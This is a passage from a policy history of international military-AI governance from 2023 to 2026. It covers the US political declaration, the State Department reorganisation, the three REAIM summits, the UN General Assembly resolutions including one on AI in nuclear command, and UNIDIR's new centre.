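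The administration deliberately kept these talks apart from its diplomacy on civilian AI. In the same week as the plenary, the UN General Assembly adopted a US-led resolution on "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI. A senior official told reporters that the drafters had left out military uses because they wanted consensus. Military AI was more controversial, and the arms control bureau already had a process for it.

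### The argument over a voluntary text

The Arms Control Association, a Washington group that generally favours treaties, published its criticism, *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023), on the day of the launch. In it, Michael Klare called the principles "comprehensive and commendable" but not readily enforceable. Any government, including the American one, could endorse them and then violate them with impunity. His colleague Shannon Bugos pointed to US resistance to a binding treaty in the CCW, and the association urged Washington to support negotiations there.

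Stop Killer Robots was much harsher. One of its officials called the text "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and accused the United States of trying to undermine a future treaty.

In March 2024, a State Department official answered the charge about the treaty, telling Breaking Defense that the Geneva talks were important but their disagreements would continue, and that governments should not let them hold up progress elsewhere. The declaration also covered things that the Geneva talks did not, such as intelligence software that helps designate targets. Mortelmans answered the complaint about enforcement by saying that the declaration was "not just a piece of paper", because the follow-up would help states meet the standards.

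Others outside government made a similar case. Lauren Kahn, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the declaration a building block for international coordination. *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, acknowledged that the declaration was neither a binding treaty nor a detailed regulatory framework, but called it "a blueprint for a growing consensus".

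The officials were right that endorsing the declaration did not commit a state to oppose a treaty. The final text includes a promise not to prejudice discussions in other forums. Austria, which chaired the working group on oversight, was also one of the leading advocates of binding rules on autonomous weapons, so if the declaration was meant to draw support away from a treaty, it did not succeed with Austria.

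Their argument about disagreement in the CCW is weaker, because the United States helped cause the deadlock it cited as a reason for preferring an alternative. But a change in the US position alone would not have ended the deadlock, since Russia could still have objected.

No one really answered Klare's point about enforcement. Endorsing states promised to release "appropriate information" on what they had done, but the declaration sets no format or deadline and names no body to receive it. A binding treaty would not automatically have solved the enforcement problem, because inspectors would still have needed a way to check software inside another country's weapons. But it would at least have created an obligation that outlasted the government that accepted it.

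### The reorganisation of 2025

President Trump returned to office in January 2025, and on 22 April Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a plan to reduce the State Department's US-based staff by 15 percent. *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (Kimball, 2025) reported that the number of bureaus and offices would fall from 734 to 602. ADS would merge with the nonproliferation bureau, with one assistant secretary doing the work of two. The under secretary would also take on counterterrorism, international narcotics and a new Bureau of Emerging Threats.

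Current and former officials told Kimball that the merger would probably reduce the government's capacity for arms control, since fewer senior people would have less time for it. Two former deputy assistant secretaries, Schwartz and Wier (2025), disagreed in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration’s Plans*. They argued that the line between the two bureaus was hard to explain to foreigners or even to fellow appointees, as both had offices working on biological weapons. They saw Russia and China's lack of interest in arms control as the real obstacle to it. They also thought that a larger portfolio would give the under secretary more influence in a department where officials responsible for regions usually prevail. But they said the benefits depended on money and staff, and warned that the under secretary's own office was too small for the job.

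The staff cuts came on 11 July. Bloomberg News' *State Department Starts Laying Off 1,300 Staff in Major Purge* (2025) cited an internal notice that listed 1,107 civil servants and 246 foreign service officers, and gave a total of nearly 3,000 departures under the reorganisation.

Two of the losses bear directly on AI diplomacy. The first was the entire office responsible for multilateral disarmament, according to Mark Goodman, who had retired from the department in February after thirty years in nuclear policy. In The Steady State's *July 11 2025 A Sad Day For American* (2025), Goodman wrote that the department had given no reason and that nobody with the necessary experience would be left to guide US delegations in the UN's disarmament bodies. Goodman opposed the cuts, and the United States kept sending delegations, including to the CCW in November 2026. But drafting and clearing their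 instructions takes skill, and new staff would have had to learn it.

The department also lost technical expertise. The Biden administration had appointed a special envoy for critical and emerging technology, whose office coordinated policy on AI, quantum computing and biotechnology. Nextgov's *State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements* (2025) cites a former official as saying that the department had largely eliminated this office and the one for science and technology cooperation. AI specialists from the two offices had been due to move to the cyber and digital policy bureau. Schwartz and Wier had expected the Bureau of Emerging Threats to build on the envoy's work, but a month after they wrote, most of the envoy's office was gone.

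The merged bureau was called Arms Control and Nonproliferation (ACN). Thomas DiNanno, the new under secretary, defended the merger before the Senate in March 2026, testifying that the old bureaus were "often at odds with each other" (DiNanno, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, 2026). The next day Representative Keith Self praised the merger for uniting the people who negotiate treaties with those who work on verification (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Europe Subcommittee Chairman Self Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing*, 2026). But the Obama administration had already put arms control and verification in one bureau in 2010, over Senator Lugar's objections.

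### Which bureau now deals with AI

The Bureau of Emerging Threats is now responsible for AI as a security threat. It had existed on paper since the reorganisation, but the department formally launched it only in March 2026. Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* names Anny Vu, a career diplomat, as its head and lists five offices: cyber security, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment. The bureau reports to DiNanno, as ACN does. The department did not reveal the bureau's budget or staff size.

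In a single sentence on AI, DiNanno said the bureau is in charge of the department's response to security threats from AI. Its tasks include persuading other countries to treat American AI security as the "gold standard" and making adversaries pay a price for malicious uses of the technology. Self also lists lethal autonomous weapons among the bureau's subjects, but DiNanno did not mention them in his written statement. If Self is right, the subject that brought arms control diplomats into AI has moved out of the arms control bureau but remains under the same under secretary.

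The purpose has changed more than the organisation chart shows. Officials used the declaration to address what the United States and its partners should require of their own armed forces. The new bureau deals mainly with what other countries might do to the United States. Officials told ABC News, in *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others*, that its mission is to anticipate and respond to adversaries' use of advanced technology, and named Iran, China, Russia and North Korea.

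One bureau could do both tasks, but there is little public sign that anyone is still doing the earlier one. DiNanno's 21 pages of testimony cover arms control, exports of unmanned aircraft and AI threats, but not the declaration. His account of ACN's first six months is about civil nuclear agreements, export controls and refused visas. No report of the plenary planned for 2025 has emerged. In 2026 the United States declined to sign the text of the third summit in the series where it had launched the declaration.

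The declaration is probably dormant. The US has not publicly announced a withdrawal and would not need to, because a government that loses interest in a voluntary text can stop holding meetings. The other endorsing states can still follow the ten measures, and the Pentagon policies from which the drafters took them did not depend on the declaration. But the follow-up depended heavily on one bureau in Washington, which no longer exists in the same form.

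### AI as a tool for checking the biological weapons ban

The one AI project that clearly remains with the arms control officials uses AI as a tool for arms control. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that he wanted an AI system to verify the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. The convention has no inspectorate, and decades of efforts to agree on one have failed.

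The bureau had raised a similar idea in May 2023, when Stewart told the Conference on Disarmament that AI could help to "solve complex verification challenges" and increase confidence that states were keeping their commitments. She did not propose a system for any particular treaty.

Biological weapons would be among the hardest cases. Laboratories that make vaccines use much of the same equipment and knowledge as those that make weapons, so an inspector has to judge intentions as well as objects. AI might help by searching scientific papers, trade records and satellite images for unusual patterns. It could not show what was happening inside a laboratory whose government refused access, and other parties would want to know who had trained the system and on what data before they accepted an accusation based on its output. They would also have to agree to give AI a formal role in the treaty.

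Six months after the speech, the proposal was not yet a working system. DiNanno told the Senate that ACN was "trying to make the President's vision" a reality "in the very near term", and that its staff were working with other agencies on enforcing the convention. He gave no design, budget or date, and named no government that had agreed to take part.

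## 2023 to 2026: the three REAIM summits

Bonnie Jenkins announced the US declaration at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which the Netherlands and South Korea held in The Hague in February 2023. The second summit was in Seoul in September 2024, and the third was in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. At each summit, governments could endorse a short text that was not legally binding. The United States and China both endorsed the first text, only the United States endorsed the second, and neither endorsed the third.

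### Why two governments built a summit outside the UN

The idea for the summit goes back to a motion in the Dutch parliament in April 2019. (DutchNews.nl's *Dutch, US sign call to action over responsible use of AI* (2023) dates the motion to 2021, probably by mistake.) In June 2023, the foreign and defence ministers reported in a letter to the lower house that the summit had fulfilled the motion (Tweede Kamer, *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie*, 2023). An internal memo from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Resultaten REAIM en afronding Motie Koopmans* (2023), shows that the government itself chose AI as the subject.

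The two ministries organised the summit together, and the foreign ministry's security policy directorate planned the follow-up. South Korea's foreign minister co-hosted the summit. In 2024 the South Korean foreign and defence ministries jointly ran the Seoul summit. Responsibility therefore stayed with diplomats and defence officials, as it had in Geneva.

The Dutch ministers told parliament that a new forum was needed because the GGE's mandate covered only autonomous weapons, and they also wanted to discuss intelligence, data analysis and decision support. They added that the summit was not an alternative place to negotiate on autonomous weapons. The Netherlands continued to argue for the two-tiered approach in the CCW.

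In the internal memo, officials told the minister that binding agreements on military AI make sense only if enough countries support them, a point the letter leaves out. If so, the first job was to get many governments interested, and a summit was a quick way to do it. The hosts could consult widely, write a text and invite others to endorse it, without the veto that any party has in the CCW.

South Korea also wanted to raise its standing. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) called the country a "global pivotal state" and presented REAIM and the civilian AI summit it had hosted in May 2024 as part of its leadership on AI norms.

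### How it differed from a treaty meeting

The Government of the Netherlands' *Registration now open for REAIM Summit 2023* (2022) announced that outside experts and "other interested parties" could sign up on a website for the summit in The Hague. About 2,000 people from more than 100 countries took part, including 80 government delegations. Outside organisations ran most of the 45 or more break-out sessions. Companies showed their products in a "Responsible Innovation Hub", and there were demonstrations of robot dogs. Amnesty International asked participants to sign a petition against killer robots.

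Technology companies had played little part in the CCW talks, but in The Hague officials could ask them directly how they developed military AI, and the answers varied. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* reports that the companies behind Future Combat Air Systems, a large European defence project, had created an expert commission on responsible use and brought in civil society, while others apparently built and sold their systems without much openness or concern about ethics.

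On the second day, the 80 government delegations, many headed by ministers, discussed the text behind closed doors, without companies or researchers. The organisers had not invited Russia, whereas a CCW chair has to admit every party to the treaty. Before the summit, the organisers had spent a year and a half consulting a group of countries from all regions. They had also talked to companies, academics and campaigners, which gave companies and researchers a chance to influence the text.

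### The Hague, February 2023: the "Call to Action"

The 25-point Call to Action (REAIM 2023) is mostly about learning and talking. The endorsing states promised to work to ensure that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions when using AI. They stressed human oversight and agreed that military personnel should understand the systems they use well enough to know their limits. They invited one another to write national strategies and asked companies to share good practices as far as national security and commercial secrecy allowed.

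The Call acknowledges that an armed force may put itself at a disadvantage by adopting AI too late, and may cause inadvertent harm by adopting it without enough testing. A defence ministry could endorse both statements without changing its plans. The Call contains no ban, deadline or reporting requirement.

The scope was new. After almost ten years of talks on autonomous weapons, governments from every region had endorsed a text on military AI as a whole. The US declaration, launched at the same summit, was more specific but was still only an American document.

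Human rights experts and academics complained that the Call was not legally binding and did not address AI-guided drones, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*. Computer scientist Stuart Russell questioned whether "responsible AI" could prevent unethical military uses.

Accounts differ on how many endorsed it. The Dutch foreign minister put the number at more than 60 in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event* (Hoekstra, 2023). Just Security counted 57 states, as did Javadi and Onderco in *What does global military AI governance need*. In June the Dutch ministers told parliament only that more than 50 had endorsed it. Hoekstra's figure was probably a little too high.

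China endorsed the Call, although it also recommended working through the UN. A Reuters report from A Coruña, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026), leaves China out of the states that endorsed the earlier texts. But the ministers' letter to the Tweede Kamer names the United States and China as the two most important players to have joined the Call. Reuters itself reported China's signature in 2023, and again in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* (Lee, 2024).

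About 20 of the states that attended had not signed by the end of the summit, according to Courthouse News. India, Brazil, South Africa and Austria were among those that did not sign. According to Just Security, it was unclear whether governments that wanted a ban on autonomous weapons saw the new process as a help or a threat.

### Seoul, September 2024: the "Blueprint for Action"

South Korea shared the hosting of the 2024 summit more widely. The South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* (2024) lists the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts and mentions guests from more than 90 countries. Seven months earlier, South Korea, the Netherlands and Singapore had held a two-day consultation for Asia.

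The Blueprint is more specific than the Call, with 20 actions grouped under international security, putting responsible AI into practice, and future governance. *International Guidelines for Military AI* highlights its provisions on keeping people in control, assessing risks carefully and preventing anyone from using AI to build weapons of mass destruction. The Blueprint also has a clause on keeping humans involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. The US arms control bureau had dropped a similar clause from its own declaration ten months earlier, but the United States accepted this one.

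China sent a delegation and took part in the ministers' discussion but declined to endorse the text. Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* gives the nuclear language as China's main objection. Yet Xi affirmed the principle with Biden two months later, so China could accept it in some form. It may have objected to the exact wording, or to making the commitment in a text that other governments had drafted.

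The South Korean foreign ministry counted 61 endorsing states, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). China and roughly 30 other countries did not sign. Losing China made little difference to the total, but it left only one of the two leading AI powers among the endorsers.

### The Global Commission and its 2025 report

At The Hague, Hoekstra had also announced an expert commission, the Global Commission on REAIM. The Dutch foreign ministry gave it a two-year mandate, and the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, a think tank, served as its secretariat. Yun Byung-se, a former South Korean foreign minister, chaired it. The other 17 commissioners included the computer scientists Toby Walsh from Australia and Yi Zeng from China, several international lawyers, and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had worked on autonomous weapons policy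 at the Pentagon. Russell also joined, despite his doubts in The Hague. None of the commissioners came from a leading AI developer, although the Dutch ministers had said that the commission would include people from business.

Another 31 experts advised the commission, including researchers from UNIDIR and SIPRI. Ministries from the Netherlands, South Korea, Spain, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom commented on the work. The commissioners reached their own conclusions, but they had a good idea of what the host governments would think of them.

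GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025) argues that developers and armed forces should build legal and ethical compliance into a system from the first stage of design. A commander in the field can do little about a flaw that engineers introduced years earlier. The commission made five core recommendations:

- Base the development and use of military AI on international law and ethical principles.
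- Agree "at a legally binding level" that humans will keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.
- Adopt national policies that guarantee human responsibility throughout a system's life, backed by training and rigorous testing.
- Set up a permanent dialogue between states, industry and civil society, perhaps starting with a yearly REAIM meeting.
- Create a central network of experts to help governments build up their knowledge.

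The commission suggested that states could pursue the nuclear recommendation through either an international agreement or national policy declarations. This makes the recommendation less firm than it looks, because a national declaration would not normally bind anyone under international law.

Elsewhere in the report, the commissioners went further and proposed a legally binding agreement to prevent incidents involving military AI, which would require some openness in peacetime. Their model was the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, in which, after a series of accidents, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on how their ships and aircraft should behave around each other. The commissioners also raised the possibility of a framework convention on military AI.

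The commissioners considered command systems, intelligence, cyber operations and decision support as well as weapons. They recommended that companies making general-purpose AI for both civilian and military customers put in safeguards against unlawful uses and create ways to track whether armed forces have repurposed their models. Governments could then use that information to monitor where the technology ends up.

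The commission dealt more directly with the makers of frontier AI than any other part of the REAIM process. But it was mainly concerned with what happens once armed forces have a model, and it did not propose limits on how companies train their most capable models.

### A Coruña, February 2026: the "Pathways to Action"

Spain had planned to hold the third summit in the second half of 2025, but it took place on 4 and 5 February 2026. The Netherlands and South Korea helped prepare it, in what the Dutch government called a "troika" of past and present hosts. Dutch ministers reported in the Tweede Kamer's *Internationale Veiligheidsstrategie* (2025) that Spain held regional consultations in Geneva, Islamabad and Nairobi before the summit.

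The organisers accepted that the Blueprint had been thin on practical detail, so they devoted the new text to putting the principles into practice. In the 28 paragraphs of the Pathways, REAIM (2026) invites governments to:

- appoint a national focal point, such as a chief responsible AI officer;
- test each system for defined uses, and conduct legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons;
- keep audit trails, and have a way to report incidents and learn from them;
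- use decision-support software to support human judgement rather than replace it.

Much of this resembles the US declaration, but the international measures are newer. The Pathways recommends that states consider exchanging their methods for legal reviews, holding joint table-top exercises, visiting one another's facilities and setting up crisis communications. All of this is voluntary, and states would exchange methods and arrange visits only where national security allowed. The Pathways also mentions artificial general intelligence (a hypothetical AI with the full range of human abilities) and superintelligence as examples of advances that may come too fast for existing methods of checking that a system is reliable.

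The Pathways includes nothing on nuclear decisions. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore institute RSIS, attributes the omission to nuclear-armed states not wanting conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That can be only part of the reason, since the United States, Britain and France all endorsed the 2024 Blueprint, which included nuclear language. The drafters may have left the subject out to win back China's support, but China did not endorse the Pathways.

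The number of endorsements grew after the summit because governments could still join. On 5 February, 35 of the 85 states attending signed. RSIS counted 40 on 26 February. By July the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) listed 45, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan, Pakistan and Ukraine. That was still 16 fewer than the Blueprint had. The list included Austria, which had not endorsed the Call, but not the United States, China, India, Brazil or South Africa.

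Delegates gave several explanations for the low figure. Some told Waldersee that tension between the United States and its European allies had made governments hesitant to sign joint agreements, because they did not know how transatlantic relations would stand in a few months. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear their adversaries will not observe them. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said that some states were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even in a non-binding text.

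The Spanish list somewhat supports the first explanation. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, are missing from it. But Finland and Norway also border Russia, and they endorsed the text.

These explanations apply more to the hesitant middle group than to the United States. Before the summit, Just Security predicted that the United States would not take an active part. The Pentagon had issued an AI strategy in January that called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and the administration had already voted at the UN against the Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI.

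### Failing process, or finished job?

| Summit | States attending | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | 80 | 57 or 58 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | More than 90 | 61 to 63 | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 85 | 45 by July | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

These figures can be read as a sign of decline. RSIS was concerned by the drop in endorsements and thought the summits had lost momentum because of the delay. It also noted that the Pathways included only two of the commission's five core recommendations. States left out the nuclear agreement, the permanent dialogue and the expert network, the three that would have required them to negotiate or pay for something new. Just Security observed that no major military power was now strongly engaged, while much of the world's AI technology came from the United States.

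The more favourable reading is that the summits had served their main purpose by 2024, when the Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the UN General Assembly. Their first resolution received 159 votes, far more than the number of states that endorsed any REAIM text. *Toespraak minister Brekelmans bij Roundtable REAIM* (Brekelmans, 2026) described the UN resolutions as the latest step in a sequence that began with the Call. In UNODA's *Remarks at Global Commission of REAIM* (2025), the UN's disarmament chief recalled that AI was still fairly new to many states in 2023. In September 2025, 98 speakers raised disarmament and international security in the General Assembly's annual debate, and many of them mentioned AI. This attention was not all due to the summits, because AI had become far more prominent, including on the battlefield in Ukraine.

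On balance, the favourable reading is right about the first two summits. The same two governments took the subject to the UN within weeks of the Seoul summit, having consulted other states about it for the previous two years. But this reading does not fit A Coruña, where the hosts drafted a third text and asked states to endorse it, so they had not decided that their work was over.

More governments went to A Coruña than to The Hague, so the fall in support does not show that they had lost interest in the format. The biggest loss was the United States, which also opposed the UN resolution and let its own declaration lapse. It had turned away from rules on military AI in general rather than from REAIM in particular.

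The summits were also meant to involve companies, which the UN process cannot easily do. It is hard to tell how well they succeeded. In the Pathways, three years after The Hague, states were still promising to "raise awareness" of the summit texts among their own industries and asking future hosts to strengthen links with industry. This suggests that many companies attended the summits but fewer took up the texts.

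It is unclear who those future hosts might be. South Korea had offered to host the second summit before the first, in The Hague, was over. The A Coruña summit ended without any sign of a fourth, although Brekelmans said there that REAIM was "here to stay", and RSIS still knew of no plan for one in late February 2026. If governments do meet again, RSIS would like them to carry out the three outcome documents they have instead of writing more.

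## 2024 to 2026: military AI moves to the UN General Assembly, and UNIDIR expands

A few weeks after the Seoul summit of September 2024, the Netherlands and South Korea submitted a draft resolution on military AI to the First Committee. The committee includes every UN member, which a summit does not, and can put a text to a vote, unlike the CCW. The two governments have introduced a new version every autumn since. Meanwhile, UNIDIR went from writing background papers for diplomats to running a permanent centre on AI, with money from all five recognised nuclear powers.

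### Three years of resolutions

| Year | Main step the sponsors proposed | Votes in favour in the First Committee |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A report by the Secretary-General on the views of states and others | 165 |
| 2025 | Three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026 | 166 |
| 2026 | A "structured dialogue" in Geneva in 2027 and 2028 | 171 |

The first text committed governments to very little. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* lists the dangers the text covered, including an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of military AI to armed groups. The sponsors encouraged states to address these dangers and the opportunities at every level from national to global. In the final version, the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* (2024), states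 also affirmed that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies throughout the life cycle of military AI.

The Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to collect views from states, companies and others. This is a common first step at the UN because it takes little effort and sponsors can learn from the replies what other governments might accept. In the First Committee, the United States voted for the resolution, only Russia and North Korea voted against it, and six states abstained. China had just declined to endorse the Seoul summit's Blueprint, but it did not oppose the resolution.

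The Secretary-General published the replies in a report in June 2025. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, by Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, calls it the first report on military AI by the head of the UN. It includes submissions from governments, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the Red Cross and the Global Commission on REAIM. Many states pointed out that private companies build and maintain much of the technology. But states also insisted that governance decisions "should remain the sole prerogative of states", as SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) notes.

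Disarmament diplomats handled the second resolution like any other text on weapons. The Dutch permanent representative to the Conference on Disarmament told the First Committee that AI could protect civilians and prevent wars "in the right hands" (Kingdom of the Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80*). According to a United Nations transcript of 6 November 2025, the sponsors had discussed the draft with individual governments, in small groups, in a core group of states from different regions and in open consultations. The draft needed only a majority to pass, but these consultations were worthwhile because an Assembly resolution is a recommendation, and its weight depends largely on how many governments support it.

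This time the Assembly scheduled a three-day meeting in Geneva, where states would discuss the Secretary-General's report, "existing and emerging normative proposals" (suggestions for binding or non-binding rules) and next steps. UNODA would then send the First Committee a "factual summary", so delegations could disagree without having to negotiate a joint conclusion.

UNODA also held its own *Military AI, Peace & Security* dialogues in 2025. They consisted of two webinars and a workshop, and UNODA started an accompanying podcast.

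### Why the United States and Russia voted no

The First Committee approved the 2025 text by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The United States changed sides and voted against it, as did Russia, North Korea, Israel and Burundi. The United States explained its vote by warning of "creating a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", as quoted in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025). The full Assembly adopted the resolution in December with 167 votes in favour and again 5 against.

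A three-day discussion and a summary fall far short of centralized control, but the American objection was about where the process might lead, and that concern was not absurd. The sponsors began with a report, moved on to a meeting and then proposed two years of meetings. So far, though, these steps have produced only more discussion, and none has given the UN power over any country's technology.

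The objection was also specific to AI. In its *Explanation of vote* on the same group of resolutions, the United States said it was pleased to join consensus on a text about the security of information and communications technologies, while warning against "exorbitant costs" to the UN budget. Three months later, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against a UN scientific panel on civilian AI, as AP (2026) reported.

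Russia had opposed the military AI resolution from the start. At the Geneva meeting in June 2026, its representative firmly opposed any binding measures, but the resolution contained none, so this does not fully explain Russia's vote against it. Russia may have shared the American worry about what would follow. It also had little reason to favour a process started by the hosts of a summit to which it had not been invited.

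The two governments had different records on the subject, but their votes had the same practical effect. The sponsors could pass a resolution without either government's support but could not make either one attend a meeting or change its military practices.

### The Geneva exchanges of June 2026

States and NGOs met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 for the first UN meeting of its kind on military AI. The United States did not attend. Klare reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) that participants heard from government and academic experts on how armed forces were using AI, including for targeting and for recommending courses of action to commanders.

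One of the examples was US forces' use of the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran during the US and Israeli airstrikes of February to April 2026. Software of this kind fell outside the CCW group's mandate, so the exchanges gave governments a place to discuss it, though the United States did not take part.

Many participants worried about speed. If software shortens the time between finding a target and attacking it, officers have less time to notice that the software is wrong, and a crisis may escalate before anyone has thought it through. Some raised the same concern about nuclear command and control.

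The proposals ranged from a legally binding ban on using AI in targeting systems to exchanges of information and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants did not agree on any of them, though they mostly agreed that they should keep talking. The South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, suggested that governments use the next few months to think about what the General Assembly should do in the autumn.

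*AI in the Military Domain* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, suggests that the exchanges could lead to a single forum, open to every state, for military AI and related issues. It also predicts difficulties because so many initiatives already exist and the great powers are reluctant to make rules together. The great powers' reluctance is the more serious problem, because governments can merge overlapping meetings, but a new forum would not by itself give the United States or Russia a reason to accept limits.

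### What the "structured dialogue" provides for

On 30 October 2026, the First Committee approved the third resolution with 171 votes in favour. Nguyen (2026), in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*, reports that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI. The dialogue will take place in Geneva in 2027 and 2028 and, as a General Assembly process, is for all UN members rather than only invited or like-minded states.

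According to SIPRI, states have not yet agreed on the policy outcomes they want from either the UN talks or REAIM, and they are due to discuss this in the dialogue itself. They might work towards a treaty, a political declaration or a set of good practices, or only arrange more meetings.

Military AI at the UN is therefore roughly where autonomous weapons were in the CCW between 2014 and 2016, when experts met informally. But the CCW parties needed consensus to move on to a formal group, whereas a majority in the General Assembly can create the next stage. The sponsors have used majority votes this way three times. A majority would help them less if they wanted binding rules, because the states that voted against could stay out of any treaty.

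The resolution also leaves autonomous weapons to a separate process. A different 2026 resolution covers them, and 163 states supported it, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

### The resolution on AI in nuclear command and control

In 2025 Mexico and other states proposed a resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the network of sensors, headquarters and radio links through which leaders learn of an attack and send orders to their nuclear forces. NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) reported the sponsors' concern that technical problems with AI could lead to the accidental use of nuclear weapons. For example, false or corrupted data could make an attack appear to be under way.

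The First Committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. (Klare dates the vote to 6 November, but NHK reported it on 1 November.) The full Assembly voted in December, with 118 in favour, 9 against and 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations record. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it (the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea), as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, did not vote against it.

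In the resolution, the Assembly demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over these systems until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States opposed the resolution despite their joint commitment of 2022, which covered only actions critical to decisions on using the weapons. The resolution covers the whole command network, and the three may have objected to that wider scope, or to nuclear rules drafted largely by states without nuclear weapons.

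Disarmament campaigners thought the text too mild. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* pointed out that the resolution did not necessarily rule out putting AI into nuclear command systems, but called it an important step and urged every state to support it. The resolution also encourages states to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures, which could be useful even if no one can inspect the software. A nuclear-armed state might explain which tasks it will not give to AI, so that a rival does not have to guess in a crisis.

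The Dutch and South Korean text included the opportunities of military AI, whereas Mexico argued in the same session that governments should avoid "a narrative of the benefits" of AI for military purposes, because more efficient armed forces were not the same as fewer wars (Reaching Critical Will). This difference probably accounts for some of the gap between the 167 votes for the Dutch and South Korean resolution and the 118 for the one on nuclear command. The subject accounts for more of the gap, because nuclear-armed states and the allies they protect have much more at stake in a text on nuclear command than in a general discussion of military AI.

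The Assembly's vote matters less for the nuclear danger than the 2024 Biden–Xi statement, which came from two governments that have nuclear weapons. Most of the states that voted for Mexico's text have no nuclear command system to keep under human control.

### UNIDIR, from briefing papers to a permanent centre

When governments began to look for advice on military AI, UNIDIR was well placed to give it because it had studied autonomous weapons since the CCW talks began. In 2014 it started a series of papers on what it called the weaponization of increasingly autonomous technologies. One of the first discussed what "meaningful human control" might mean, and a 2018 paper was a primer on AI for CCW delegates. Many delegates were disarmament specialists with no technical training, who needed to understand what learning systems were before they could negotiate about them.

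The institute then began to help organise the diplomacy as well. UNIDIR (2026) says it advised all three REAIM hosts, starting well before the first summit in 2023. It designed and ran the 2025 regional consultations and contributed expertise to the Global Commission. Its report on those consultations, published at A Coruña, compares national policies and covers procurement, crisis management and how armed forces respond when an AI system fails. UNIDIR also trains diplomats, including through an AI fellowship for women diplomats.

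UNIDIR used its contacts to bring in people who seldom attend disarmament meetings. It set up its Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics in partnership with Microsoft. A session described in Digital Watch's *WS #123 Responsible AI in Security Governance Risks and Innovation* included people from industry, universities, humanitarian organisations, armed forces and the judiciary. At A Coruña, UNIDIR staff also discussed confidence-building measures with researchers from Tsinghua University, who run an unofficial dialogue on AI and security with the Brookings Institution. By then, the Chinese and US governments had little official contact on the subject through REAIM.

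In the summer of 2026, UNIDIR established a Center of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, the UN's first permanent platform on those subjects. The institute's director, Robin Geiss, said the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France had all contributed money, according to *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News.

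UNIDIR depends mainly on voluntary contributions, so support from these five governments matters. It is also surprising, because two of the five had voted against the Dutch and Korean resolution in 2025, four had voted against the one on nuclear command, and the United States had stayed away from the June exchanges. The simplest explanation is that funding research does not commit a government to anything. It also gives each of the five a connection to a centre that its rivals are funding.

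On 20 October 2026 Geiss announced that a new forum for "actors from every relevant sector and all over the world" would launch within the centre two days later. The Associated Press described it as the first international forum for the key players on the subject, although the REAIM summits had brought together governments, companies and researchers since 2023. Geiss was vague about what the forum would do but more specific about two other projects, one on responsible behaviour by industry and another on the misuse of AI by armed groups. He said these groups were already using AI to plan and carry out operations.

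### What a research institute can do, and what it cannot

UNIDIR can start work without a mandate agreed by every state. Its researchers can work all year and publish a comparison of national policies without asking Russia or the United States to approve the text.

A research institute can also cover a wider range of subjects than treaty negotiators can. States negotiating a treaty write obligations for states, so they tend to address companies and armed groups only indirectly. An institute can invite a software developer to explain how a system fails, or study how an armed group uses a commercial model, without first deciding whether either belongs in an international agreement.

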